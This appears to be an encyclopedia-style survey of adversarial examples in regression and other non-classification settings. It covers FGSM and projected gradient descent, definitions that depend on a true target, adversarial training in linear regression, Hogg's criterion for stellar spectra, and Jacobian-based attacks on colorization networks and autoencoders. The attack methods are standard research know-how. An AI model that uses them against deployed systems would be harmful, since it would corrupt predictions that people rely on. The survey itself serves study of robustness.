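# Adversarial examples in regression and in learning without labels

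## What an adversarial example is, and why the definition needs a true target

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The best-known cases come from image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a barely perceptible change could make a deep neural network mislabel an image, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures. Attacks on simpler models, such as spam filters, are older, but research grew quickly after that paper.

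Researchers have since attacked models that predict numbers, reconstruct medical scans, generate pictures, sort data into groups and play games. It is harder to say what counts as a wrong output for these models. A person can see that an altered photograph still shows a panda, but nobody can tell the right price of a house by looking at an altered row of housing statistics.

Most of the classic results are in supervised learning, where a model learns from inputs paired with correct outputs. The output is a label in classification and one or more numbers in regression. In unsupervised learning, the training inputs come without correct outputs, and the model has to find structure in the inputs. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns from the rewards its actions bring. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reviews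 nearly thirty attack methods but covers only supervised classification, leaving the other settings to future work.

### Attacking an image classifier

The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, correctly labelled a panda, and added a faint pattern that looks like noise. GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence. The pattern changed no pixel by more than .007 on the network's internal scale, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

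That .007 is the perturbation budget, usually written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. The size of the change is measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of their absolute sizes. In a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, with brightness running from 0 to 1, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1. Shifting a single pixel by 0.5 is a change of 0.5 in all three norms. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 therefore allows only the first change, while a budget of 1 in ℓ1 or ℓ2 allows only the second.

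Goodfellow and his co-authors also supplied a cheap way to spend the budget, the fast gradient sign method. Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to lower a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the output for the input x is far from the correct label y. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises it. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full ε:

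x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

A linear model shows why such small changes can cause large errors. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight. For the 784-pixel digit and an ε of .25, the increase is 196 times that average size. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels itself out, which is why the definition requires a deliberate change. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to share this weakness. At ε = .25 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their attack raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%, with the deeper network averaging 97.6% confidence in its answers.

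A change of a quarter of the brightness range is noticeable. They defended it on the grounds that MNIST images are almost pure black and white, and that people still read the altered digits without difficulty. The budget therefore depends on a human judgement that the correct label has not changed.

The fast gradient sign method assumes that the loss keeps rising in a straight line across the whole budget. Projected gradient descent, its iterated form, drops that assumption. It takes a small step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats:

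xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The operator Π moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. Under ℓ∞, it does this by clipping each pixel. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist and that such attacks would rarely find them.

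Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, which raises the loss on the correct label without specifying which wrong output should result. A targeted attack picks an output t in advance and lowers the loss on t, so the one-step version becomes x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, t)). The distinction matters in practice when there are many labels. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in the panda example, has separate labels for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and an untargeted attack may only swap one for the other. Wiyatno and colleagues note that a targeted attack can aim to make the model label the dog an airplane.

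Computing these gradients requires full knowledge of the model, and an attack that uses this knowledge is called a white-box attack. A black-box attacker can at most observe the model's outputs. Such an attacker can build a separate model, make adversarial examples for it, and use them against the real one. This relies on transfer, which means that an adversarial example made for one model also succeeds against another. Transferred attacks are usually weaker. The most robust networks of Mądry and colleagues kept over 89% accuracy on digits under the strongest attacks and over 95% under black-box and transfer attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 46% and 64%.

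All these attacks leave the trained model unchanged, unlike poisoning, in which the attacker plants malicious points in the training data. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) applies poisoning to regression models.

### What counts as a mistake

The gradient formulas use y, the correct label of the original image, on the assumption that it is still correct for the altered one. This assumption does little harm for small changes to photographs, but it needs more care in a definition, and researchers have never agreed on the wording. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) acknowledged that no standard definition existed and argued for measuring mistakes against "some absolute standard of correct behavior". He treated human labellers as only the best available approximation to that standard.

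*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) gives three definitions of an adversarial example x′ made by altering an input x, where f is the model and c is the function that gives every input its true label. The "prediction change" definition requires only that the model's output change (f(x′) ≠ f(x)). The "corrupted instance" definition requires the new output to differ from the original input's true label (f(x′) ≠ c(x)). The third requires it to differ from the altered input's own true label (f(x′) ≠ c(x′)). All three agree if the model was right about the original input and the alteration doesn't change the true label. But if an attacker alters an image of a 3 until it really is a 9, and the model's label changes from 3 to 9, the attack succeeds under the first two definitions and fails under the third, because 9 is now the correct label. *Disentangling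 Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) excludes such cases by requiring that the original label remain the most probable one for the altered input.

The fullest treatment of the point is by Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. A counterfactual explanation tells someone how an input would have had to differ for the model to decide otherwise: with a higher salary and one loan fewer, the bank's system would have approved your application. Researchers find counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples by solving the same optimization problem, a search for a nearby input with a different output, and some had concluded that the two are one thing under two names. Freiesleben's reply is to imagine a classifier that is always right. It has counterfactuals, since some image close to any given 3 is a 9. It has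 no adversarial examples, since nothing fools it. Error must therefore be part of the definition. On his account x′ is adversarial to x if

- x′ lies within a distance ε of x,
- f(x′) differs from f(x), and
- f(x′) differs from the true label of x′.

The true target is the correct output for the altered input, whatever the model returns. Freiesleben concludes that only an input with a ground truth can be adversarial. If experts disagree about the label, or the input depicts nothing, an attacker can change the output at will without producing an adversarial example. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) formally imposes the same restriction. Its ground-truth classifier has an extra value for "nonrelevant" inputs, which can never be adversarial examples. The restriction is reasonable, because a changed output can be an error only if a correct output exists. But it excludes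 some behaviour that most engineers would call a fault, such as a network labelling pure static a panda with near certainty.

Freiesleben acknowledges that misclassification comes about "more or less by accident in the image domain" and that nobody has formalized it without true labels, which are often expensive or unknown. He explains that it happens so reliably because real images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and the classes lie far apart within it. The nearest input with a different output is therefore very likely to be one that the model has never learned to handle, not a real member of the other class.

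Freiesleben suggests using causal knowledge instead of labels to identify adversarial examples. Suppose a bank's system rejects a loan applicant but approves her when she claims two more pets than she owns. We can see that something has gone wrong without knowing whether she would repay the loan, because pets have no bearing on repayment. He suggests treating adversarial examples in general as small modifications of causally irrelevant features that unjustly influence the prediction. This requires a structural causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes, or at least a graph of which variables influence which. Both are extremely hard to obtain. He adds that causal models may not be suitable for pixels and sounds at all, though he hopes that partial causal knowledge, or models of whole objects instead of pixels, would often be enough.

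The proposal looks promising for tables of meaningful features, where a loan officer could probably list the irrelevant columns. It is much less useful for images, where adversarial examples are most common. It also misses cases where a small change to a relevant feature changes the model's output too much, such as when an attacker doubles the loan on offer by adding ten euros to their declared salary.

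### Where the definition strains

Freiesleben confines his definitions to supervised classification and expects many of them to extend easily, but a literal extension to regression fails. Suppose a house is worth $310,000 and a model estimates $312,400. The estimate is "wrong" because the two numbers differ, as they do for almost every real-valued prediction. Nearly any small change to the input will also change the estimate by a few cents, so the definition, applied literally, makes almost every neighbouring input adversarial.

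The definition can be repaired by setting a tolerance, τ, and counting a numerical prediction as right if its error is no larger than τ. An altered input is then adversarial if the prediction was within τ of the true target before the change and is further than τ from it afterwards. Somebody has to choose τ, because regression has no natural margin like the one that separates one label from another, as *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) notes. The choice should depend on how the prediction will be used, and it affects the results, since a stricter tolerance raises an attack's success rate even though neither the model nor the attack has changed. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024), which states that regression has no formal definition of an adversarial attack, avoids the choice by looking for the point within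 the perturbation budget that moves the output furthest. This measures the size of the deviation but doesn't establish whether it matters.

A tolerance does not help if the perturbation also changes the correct value. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, attacked models that predict, among other things, Boston house prices and the number of murders in a community. The inputs to the murder model include income per head and the police budget, and the attacker could shift every feature by up to 0.1 after normalization. Making a digit's pixels slightly greyer does not change which digit it is, but a community with a slightly lower income and police budget may well have a different expected number of murders.

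Nguyen and Raff point out that in regression the output must change when the input does. Ideally, a model would be penalised only when its output changes more than the true function does between the same two points. Because the true function is unknown, their defence estimates the permissible change from the data. If the most similar training example has a target that differs by a certain amount, the model's output may vary by that amount nearby without penalty. They score the attacks more crudely, by squared error against the original target, and acknowledge in a footnote that the assumption of an unchanged target is "not absolutely true".

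If the alteration raises a house's true value from $300,000 to $310,000 but errors are still measured against the original value, a model that correctly estimates $310,000 gets an error of $10,000, while a model that stays at $300,000 gets an error of zero, although its estimate is now $10,000 too low. This distortion may be slight at small budgets, but no one can measure it without the true function.

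Other tasks have no single correct output, so there is no true value around which to set a tolerance. A program that colours a black-and-white photograph of a car could reasonably make the car red or blue. A program that draws a cat on request can produce many acceptable pictures. A clustering algorithm, which sorts data into groups without labels, might divide a shop's customers by age or by spending, and neither division is the true one.

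### Three stand-ins for the true target

Experiments outside classification need something to score an attack against all the same. A reference output is the output that takes the place of an unknown true target, and the most common choice is the model's own output on the unaltered input. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) counts an attack on a regression network N as successful when

‖N(φ(x)) − N(x)‖ ≥ θ

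where φ is the alteration and θ, in this formula, is the smallest deviation that counts. The reference costs one extra run of the model and is always available. What it measures is sensitivity, which amounts to error only if the clean output was about right and the truth has not moved. Wiyatno and colleagues mention an awkward case in a footnote on DeepFool, an attack that pushes an image across the nearest boundary between labels: if the model had the image wrong to begin with, the push might correct it. In regression, likewise, an attack that drags a bad prediction onto the true value scores as a success.

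A targeted attack can instead be scored by how close the model's output comes to the one the attacker chose. This score can be computed without knowing the true output, but the definition of a targeted example may still depend on it. *SoK* (2024), a systematic survey of what attackers are assumed to know, requires the chosen label to differ from the true one. It is easy to tell that the model has failed when the target is clearly wrong for the input, such as a picture of a different person, but harder when the target is plausible. The score can also understate the damage, because an output can be far from the attacker's target and still be useless to the model's owner.

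The last stand-in is a measure of harm from outside the model. In reinforcement learning, the natural measure is the return, the total reward that an agent collects over an episode, such as its final score in a video game. Two papers from 2017 introduced attacks in this setting. A collapse in the score is visible even if nobody knows the correct move at each moment. Of the three stand-ins, this one is closest to what a victim would care about, but it exists only where people already agree on how to keep score. It is also coarse, because a low total does not identify which move was wrong, and a mistake that loses no points does not affect the total.

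## Linear regression

A linear regression model predicts a weighted sum, w·x, where x is the list of features and w is the list of weights. The model is simple enough that an exact formula gives the most damaging perturbation, so an attacker doesn't need to search for it. The usual formula treats the true target as fixed, but the most damaging perturbation differs considerably when the target changes with the input.

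### The worst perturbation

Let y be the correct value for x, and let the attacker add any change δ whose norm is at most ε. Most work on the subject assumes that y remains correct afterwards. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, write this into the definition of an attack, which replaces the pair (x, y) with (x + δ, y). The error on the altered input is then

y − w·(x + δ) = (y − w·x) − w·δ

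The first part is the error that the model already makes, and the attacker has no influence over it. The second part depends on the weights and the perturbation. The dual norm of the weights, ‖w‖*, is the largest value that w·u can reach when u has a norm of at most 1, so w·δ must lie between −ε‖w‖* and ε‖w‖*. The attacker chooses whichever end of that range adds to the existing error. The largest possible squared error is therefore

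(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖*)²

The dual norm depends on the norm that limits the attacker. For an ℓ∞ budget, it is the ℓ1 norm, and the attacker shifts every feature by the full ε. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the best ℓ2 attack moves the input along w. For an ℓ1 budget, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, and the attacker changes only the feature with that weight, by the full ε. With weights (3, −4) and a budget of 0.1, these attacks move the prediction by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. If the prediction was 2 too low before the attack, the ℓ∞ attacker can make it 2.7 too low.

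In linear regression, the fast gradient sign method finds the exact ℓ∞ optimum, rather than the approximation it gives for a deep network, because the gradient of the squared error always points along w or directly against it. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues prove in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) that the same reasoning works for any convex loss that grows with the size of the error. This reasoning covers models that return a single number, so attacks on Bayesian linear regression, which returns a probability distribution, need a different score.

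### Adversarial training as a penalty on the weights

Adversarial training, the standard defence, fits the model to the worst perturbed version of each training example, so it normally requires a new attack after every adjustment to the model. In linear regression, the formula makes these attacks unnecessary. Training only has to find the weights w that minimise the average of (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖*)² over the training examples. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

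Multiplying out the square gives

(y − w·x)² + 2ε|y − w·x|‖w‖* + ε²‖w‖*²

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The other two grow with the weights, because a large weight turns a small change in a feature into a large change in the prediction. Statisticians have long penalised large weights for a different reason, to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data. Lasso adds λ‖w‖₁ to the average squared error, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Ridge regression adds λ times the squared ℓ2 norm and shrinks the weights without eliminating them.

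Ribeiro and colleagues compared adversarial training with lasso and ridge regression on the records of 442 diabetes patients. They used ten features, such as age, body mass index and blood pressure, to predict a measure of disease progression. As the attacker's budget grew, the weights from ℓ∞ adversarial training followed almost the same paths as the lasso weights under a growing penalty. Training against an ℓ2 attacker resembled ridge regression in much the same way.

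They also prove that the match is exact when all the targets are positive, each feature averages zero over the training set, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. No error y − w·x is then negative, and because the features average zero, the mean error equals the mean target ȳ whatever the weights are. The penalty becomes 2εȳ‖w‖* + ε²‖w‖*², which depends on the weights only through ‖w‖*. So some value of λ gives lasso the same solution as ℓ∞ training, although no formula converts ε into λ.

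Adversarial training stops resembling lasso when the budget is very large or very small. With a single training example, x = (2, −1) and y = 10, and an ℓ∞ attacker, it returns the weights (5, 0) for every budget below 2 and (0, 0) for every budget above 2. The weights (5, 0) fit the example exactly with the smallest possible sum of absolute weights. The jump comes at 2 because an attacker with that budget can change the input to (0, 0). Lasso would shrink the first weight gradually as λ rose.

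Ribeiro and colleagues prove a general version for models with more features than training examples. When the adversary's budget is below a computable threshold, adversarial training returns the minimum-norm interpolator, which is the set of weights with the smallest norm that fits all the training data perfectly. Lasso and ridge regression only approach such a fit as the penalty approaches zero. In synthetic data with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error fell abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold.

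A model fitted without adversarial training can therefore already have some robustness, since its weights are the ones that adversarial training would have produced. However, the attacker's norm has to match the one that the fit minimised. If a model has the smallest ℓ2 weights and faces an ℓ∞ attacker, Ribeiro and colleagues' bound on the damage grows with the square root of the number of features. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends adversarial training from linear models to kernel regression, a method for fitting curves. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) concludes that when the true function can be any smooth curve, a flexible model that fits its training data exactly has a much larger worst-case error than necessary, and that more training data can make this worse.

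One practical advantage of ℓ∞ adversarial training over lasso is that, in theory, the right budget doesn't depend on the amount of noise in the targets, which is usually unknown. For lasso, doubling the noise doubles the required λ. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this by predicting a trait of wheat plants from their genes. They set the budget using randomly generated noise, and the model did about as well as a lasso with λ tuned by cross-validation.

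### The trade-off between ordinary and adversarial error

A penalty on the weights can pull them away from the values that predict best. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculated the cost for a simple population. The features are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, the true relation is linear with weights v, and every target includes Gaussian noise with variance σ². Apart from a scaling factor, the ordinary risk, which is the expected squared error on a fresh input, is

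R(w) = σ² + ‖w − v‖²

The adversarial risk is the average of the worst-case formula, here with an ℓ2 budget. The model's error on a fresh input is Gaussian with variance R, so its average size is √(2/π)·√R, and the adversarial risk comes to

A(w) = R + 2ε√(2/π)·‖w‖·√R + ε²‖w‖²

The true weights, v, minimise R but not A, because shortening the weight vector reduces the last two terms. Javanmard and colleagues show that the best compromise between the two risks is v multiplied by some factor between 0 and 1. If the noise variance and the length of v are both 1 and ε is 0.5, the true weights have an ordinary risk of 1 and an adversarial risk of about 2.05. Halving them raises the ordinary risk to 1.25 and lowers the adversarial risk to about 1.76. More data would not remove this trade-off, since the calculation already assumes that v is known exactly.

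When data are scarce, adversarial training can reduce both risks, because it also limits overfitting. Javanmard and colleagues found that with fewer examples than features, training against a moderate budget lowered the ordinary risk. With ten examples per feature, the benefit almost disappeared, and larger budgets soon raised this risk. Without adversarial training, the ordinary risk is known to peak when the number of features equals the number of examples, where the model can first fit its training data perfectly. Larger training budgets moved this peak towards models with more features.

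Dohmatob and Scetbon extend the analysis to correlated features and to attackers limited by any norm. They derive a threshold for ordinary risk above which a model can have an adversarial risk within a constant factor of the best possible. Requiring a lower ordinary risk may mean giving up robustness. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) uses the same risk formula to track how ordinary and adversarial risk change during training.

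### When the true value moves with the input

All of these results assume that the target stays the same when the input changes. But if the true relation is linear with weights v, changing the input by δ changes the correct value by v·δ.

Suppose that a model has weights w = (3, −4) and the true weights are v = (4, −2). At x = (2, −1) both give 10. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.1 could make either of these changes:

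| Change to the input | Prediction | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1) | 10.7 | 10.6 | 0.1 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 10.1 | 9.8 | 0.3 |

The first change moves the prediction by 0.7, as far as the budget allows, but the true value moves nearly as far in the same direction. The second moves the prediction by only 0.1, while the true value moves the other way. An attacker who used the fixed-target formula would choose the first change because it moves the prediction further, even though the second causes a larger error.

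The derivation needs only one alteration. Because the true value now absorbs v·δ of the movement, the attacker can exploit only the difference between the two sets of weights, and the largest squared error becomes

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w − v‖*)²

In the example w − v is (−1, −2), so the worst error is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

Measuring error against a fixed target can also rank models in the wrong order. The weights (5, 0), which adversarial training chose for this same input, also predict 10 there. Against a fixed target, their worst error is 0.5 and the true weights' worst error is 0.6, so a model that ignores the second feature appears more robust than the true one. If the target moves with the input, the true weights make no error and (5, 0) can be wrong by 0.3. Javanmard and colleagues' trade-off also depends on assuming a fixed target. If ‖w − v‖ replaces ‖w‖ in the formula for A, every term is smallest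 when w equals v, so the most accurate model is also the most robust.

The fixed target suits an attacker who falsifies the data without changing what the data describe. If a homeowner overstates the size of her house, its value stays the same, but even a perfect model will predict the wrong price because it receives only the false figures. The fixed-target formula measures how much error such false figures can cause, whereas the moving-target formula counts only the errors that a better model would have avoided.

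The two formulas agree if the attacker may make only changes that preserve the true value, which in a linear problem means changes with v·δ = 0. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks of this kind. In the noiseless case the true weights have neither ordinary nor adversarial error, so there is no trade-off with unlimited data, but one can appear when data are limited. Suppose that the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), whose target is 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1). Adding the altered input (1, 1, 0), whose true value is also 1, changes the smallest fitting weights to (0.5, 0.5, 1). This moves the first weight closer to its true value but makes the second, which was correct, wrong. If the second feature has more than three times the variance of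 the first in the population, the ordinary error goes up, even though the extra example was correctly labelled.

Their remedy is robust self-training, a method that earlier researchers had proposed. It fits an ordinary model, uses that model to label unlabelled inputs, and then trains a robust model partly to match those labels. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression, given enough unlabelled inputs, the robust model's ordinary error is no higher than the first model's, and its adversarial error is no higher than its own ordinary error. With 500,000 extra unlabelled images, the method also raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained image classifier on CIFAR-10 from 87.3% to 91.8% on ordinary images and from 45.8% to 58.5% under attack.

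### Hogg's criterion and the spectra of stars

Outside a worked example, someone has to know which changes leave the true value alone. David W. Hogg, an astronomer at New York University, took up this problem for models that estimate a star's temperature, surface gravity and chemical composition from its spectrum, the record of its brightness at each wavelength. In *finding adversarial examples* (2019), a post on his research blog, he complained that people who attack image classifiers mostly look at the altered pictures and "say 'yikes'". He wanted a definition that a program could apply. A later post, *my definition of an adversarial attack* (2019), sets three conditions for a successful attack u:

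- u has a small, fixed ℓ2 length.
- u is orthogonal to v, the gradient that one would expect the output to have with respect to the input.
- u changes the model's output much more than a step of the same length along v would.

The second condition ensures that the change is irrelevant to the quantity being predicted. Altering a spectrum along v might, for example, make it look like the spectrum of a hotter star, and a model that then predicts a higher temperature is not making an error. The expected gradient must come from a source other than the model under attack. Hogg notes that astronomers who work with spectra have such an expectation and that people in some other fields do not.

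The third condition is hard to meet. In the example above, a step of length 0.1 in the direction (−1, −2) leaves the true value at 10 and raises the prediction by 0.22, so the whole increase is error. But a step of the same length along v = (4, −2) moves the prediction by 0.45, so the attack fails Hogg's test. His criterion identifies models that respond more to irrelevant changes than to relevant ones. Like Freiesleben's causal proposal, it misses models that respond too strongly to relevant changes. For example, if a model had exactly twice the true weights, an orthogonal change would not affect its prediction.

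Hogg expected a model's vulnerability to depend on the direction in which it predicts. A discriminative model predicts a star's properties from its spectrum, whereas a generative model predicts the spectrum from the properties. Astronomers use a generative model in reverse, by looking for the properties whose predicted spectrum best fits the observed one. In *adversarial attacks on machine-learning methods* (2019), Hogg argued that the usual attacks cannot work on generative models, and said he hoped tests would confirm this. A simple case shows why they might. Suppose each extra degree of temperature adds a fixed pattern a to the spectrum. The least-squares estimate of the temperature then depends only on the part of the spectrum that lies along a, so a change orthogonal to a worsens the fit without changing the estimate.

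Huang, Martin and colleagues, mentored by Hogg and his collaborator Soledad Villar, tested the idea in *Adversarial Attacks Against Linear and Deep-Learning Regressions in Astronomy*. They used 1,000 randomly chosen spectra from APOGEE, a large survey of stars. With the fast gradient sign method, at steps between 0.001 and 0.02, they attacked a linear regression, a Bayesian neural network called AstroNN, and The Cannon, a generative model in which the spectrum is a quadratic function of the star's properties. For each model they divided the root-mean-square error under attack by the error under random perturbations. At a step of 0.01 this ratio was 6.92 for the linear regression, 6.93 for AstroNN and 4.50 for The Cannon. They concluded that generative models seem more robust, but acknowledged that they had tried only one attack method and that their attacks were much less successful than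 the known attacks on image classifiers.

The quotient is weak evidence for that conclusion. It leaves out Hogg's orthogonality condition, so it counts changes that a correct model should follow. It also depends on how a model spreads its weights. If the random perturbations shift each pixel up or down by ε, a linear model with 100 equal weights scores 10 and one that relies on a single pixel scores 1, whichever is closer to the truth. The gap between The Cannon and the other two could reflect a real difference in robustness or just a difference in how the models spread their weights. The gap between the linear model and AstroNN is too small to mean anything.

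The gradients may also have been unreliable. In *adversarial attacks and model derivatives* (2021), Hogg reported that exact derivatives were often hard to obtain because some methods average the predictions of several networks or switch off parts of a network at random. An attack that relies on poor gradients can make a model look more robust than it is. When Villar presented the work at a 2019 workshop, astronomers disagreed about whether a successful attack would reveal anything important about a method, according to *#MLringberg2019, day 2* (2019).

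### Regression as a game against a liar

The assumption that an attack leaves the true target unchanged is easier to justify when the attacker is a person who gains from a false prediction. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) gives the example of two houses that differ only in location. One is 1 km from a railway station, and a surveyor's model values it at £500,000. The other is 4 km away and gets a much lower valuation, so its owner has a reason to understate the distance. Doing so would not change where the house is, so the original valuation would still be correct.

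Benfield and colleagues describe the situation as a game in which the learner first chooses weights w, and the adversary, who knows them, then alters some of the inputs. The attack is targeted, meaning that the adversary picks a value z, such as the true price plus a bonus, and tries to make (w·x − z)² as small as possible. The learner wants weights that give a low squared error against the true values, both on ordinary data and on the data the adversary alters in response. Many different alterations can produce the same prediction, since it depends only on the weighted sum. Benfield and colleagues assume that the adversary chooses the one that is worst for the learner.

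Earlier researchers had studied regression as a game. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu and colleagues, 2018) considered an attacker who faces several learners, and found that models trained for the resulting equilibrium were much more robust than ordinary regularized regression. Benfield and colleagues also limit how far the adversary can change the features, by requiring a minimum cosine similarity to the originals. They add this limit because a surveyor would notice if the owner claimed that a distant house was next to the station.

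Cosine similarity is an odd choice here, because it compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. An owner who doubled every figure would have a perfect similarity score, and the valuation would double too, because the prediction is w·x. The limit therefore permits some lies that any surveyor would catch, although it rules out other implausible ones.

The experiments used data on 4,898 wines, each with 11 chemical features and a quality score, and 414 houses, each with six features and a sale price. Simulated adversaries altered a tenth of the test data, aiming for values two standard deviations above the true ones. At its best settings, the new model had a lower error than both ordinary linear regression and an earlier game-based method. Those settings allowed the adversary to alter only one training example for the wines and two for the houses, with a minimum similarity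 of 0.95. When the adversary controlled many more examples, the error rose to about the level of ordinary regression. A learner who doesn't know the adversary's strength would have to guess the right settings. The simulated adversaries optimised their changes against an initial set of weights, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would perform against an adversary who has studied its final version.

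Benfield and colleagues also measured how far the adversary moved each feature, and treated a small movement as a sign of vulnerability. They suggest that wine assessors check chlorides more carefully, because chlorides moved little in the wine data. In the housing data, the date of sale and the longitude moved least, and the distance to the station moved most. But an adversary who wants to shift a linear prediction with the smallest change in ℓ2 norm moves each feature in proportion to its weight. Chlorides may therefore have moved little because the model hardly uses them. If so, by the same reasoning, the surveyor should worry most about the distance to the station.

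## Image colorization and autoencoders: the method of Balda, Behboodi and Mathar

In a linear model with one output, a single list of weights determines the worst perturbation for every input. A neural network that returns a picture has thousands of outputs, and the effect of each input pixel on each output varies from picture to picture. Balda and colleagues developed an attack on such networks in a 2018 preprint, later published in *IEEE Transactions on Signal Processing* in 2019.

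Balda, Behboodi and Mathar tested their method on two tasks, colorization and image reconstruction. In colorization, a network predicts the colours of a black-and-white photograph. In reconstruction, an autoencoder learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder compresses the picture into a short vector, the latent code, and its decoder turns the code back into a picture. Both tasks are regression because the networks predict pixel values.

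### Replacing the unknown target

The attacker wants the largest squared error that the budget allows:

maximise ‖y − f(x + η)‖² subject to ‖η‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here f is the network, η is the perturbation, y is the correct output for x, and p specifies the norm that measures the budget. For an autoencoder, the attacker knows y because the network is supposed to return x. Colorization is ill posed because a grey photograph does not contain enough information to determine the colours of its subject, so the attacker cannot calculate how far an output is from the truth.

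Even for the autoencoder, setting y = x means choosing a fixed target over one that moves with the input. Once the attacker has altered the picture, a network that copies its input faithfully should return x + η. Keeping y = x treats the perturbation as something the network should remove, so a perfect copier has an error of exactly ‖η‖.

For colorization, Balda and colleagues assume that y ≈ f(x), meaning that the network's output on the clean image is "a good although not perfect approximation" of the truth. They then use the clean output as the reference output. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018), an earlier paper without regression experiments, defined the attacker's goal as the largest possible change in the output. Both approaches lead to the same formula, but the later one makes the assumption about the clean output explicit.

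The next step approximates the network by a linear function near x:

f(x + η) ≈ f(x) + Jη

J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each output and one column for each input. Each entry gives the rate at which that output changes with that input. Putting the approximation into the squared error gives

‖y − f(x + η)‖² ≈ ‖f(x) − y‖² + 2(f(x) − y)ᵀJη + ‖Jη‖²

The first term is the error that the network already makes. The second is positive when the perturbation adds to that error and negative when it works against it. The third is the squared size of the change in the output. If y = f(x), the first two terms are zero and the problem becomes

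maximise ‖Jη‖² subject to ‖η‖ₚ ≤ ε

For a linear model with one output, J is the row of weights, and the result is (ε‖w‖*)², which is the familiar formula without the existing error.

Dropping the second term can hide the difference between a perturbation that increases the error and one that reduces it. Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, and its Jacobian has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 2). Raising both inputs by 1 changes the outputs by (3, 2), and lowering both by 1 changes them by (−3, −2). Both changes have length 3.61, so the two perturbations score the same in the simplified problem. But if the clean outputs were too low by 2 and 1, raising the inputs leaves both outputs 1 too high and reduces the length of the error from 2.24 to 1.41, while lowering them increases it to 5.83. An attacker who doesn't know y can't tell which perturbation will increase the error.

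### The worst perturbation under each norm

With an ℓ2 budget, the allowed perturbations fill a circle (or a ball, when there are more than two inputs), and J stretches it into an ellipse. The longest radius of the ellipse is ε times the largest singular value of J. The attacker moves the input in the direction that J stretches most, which is the top eigenvector of JᵀJ. In the example, JᵀJ has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 5). Its largest eigenvalue is 6.56, so the largest singular value of J is √6.56, or 2.56.

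With an ℓ1 budget, the attacker changes only one input. Each column of J gives the effect of one input on all the outputs, so the attacker picks the input with the longest column. The columns here are (2, 0) and (1, 2), with lengths 2 and 2.24, so the attacker changes the second input.

With an ℓ∞ budget, the best perturbation always lies at a corner of the allowed box, where every input moves up or down by the full ε. Two inputs give four corners, but only two cases need comparing because reversing both signs leaves the size of the output change the same. The output changes by 3.61 when the inputs move in the same direction and by 2.24 when they move in opposite directions.

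| Budget of 1 in | Best perturbation | Change in the output | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (0.62, 0.79) | (2.02, 1.58) | 2.56 |
| ℓ1 | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 2.24 |
| ℓ∞ | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | 3.61 |

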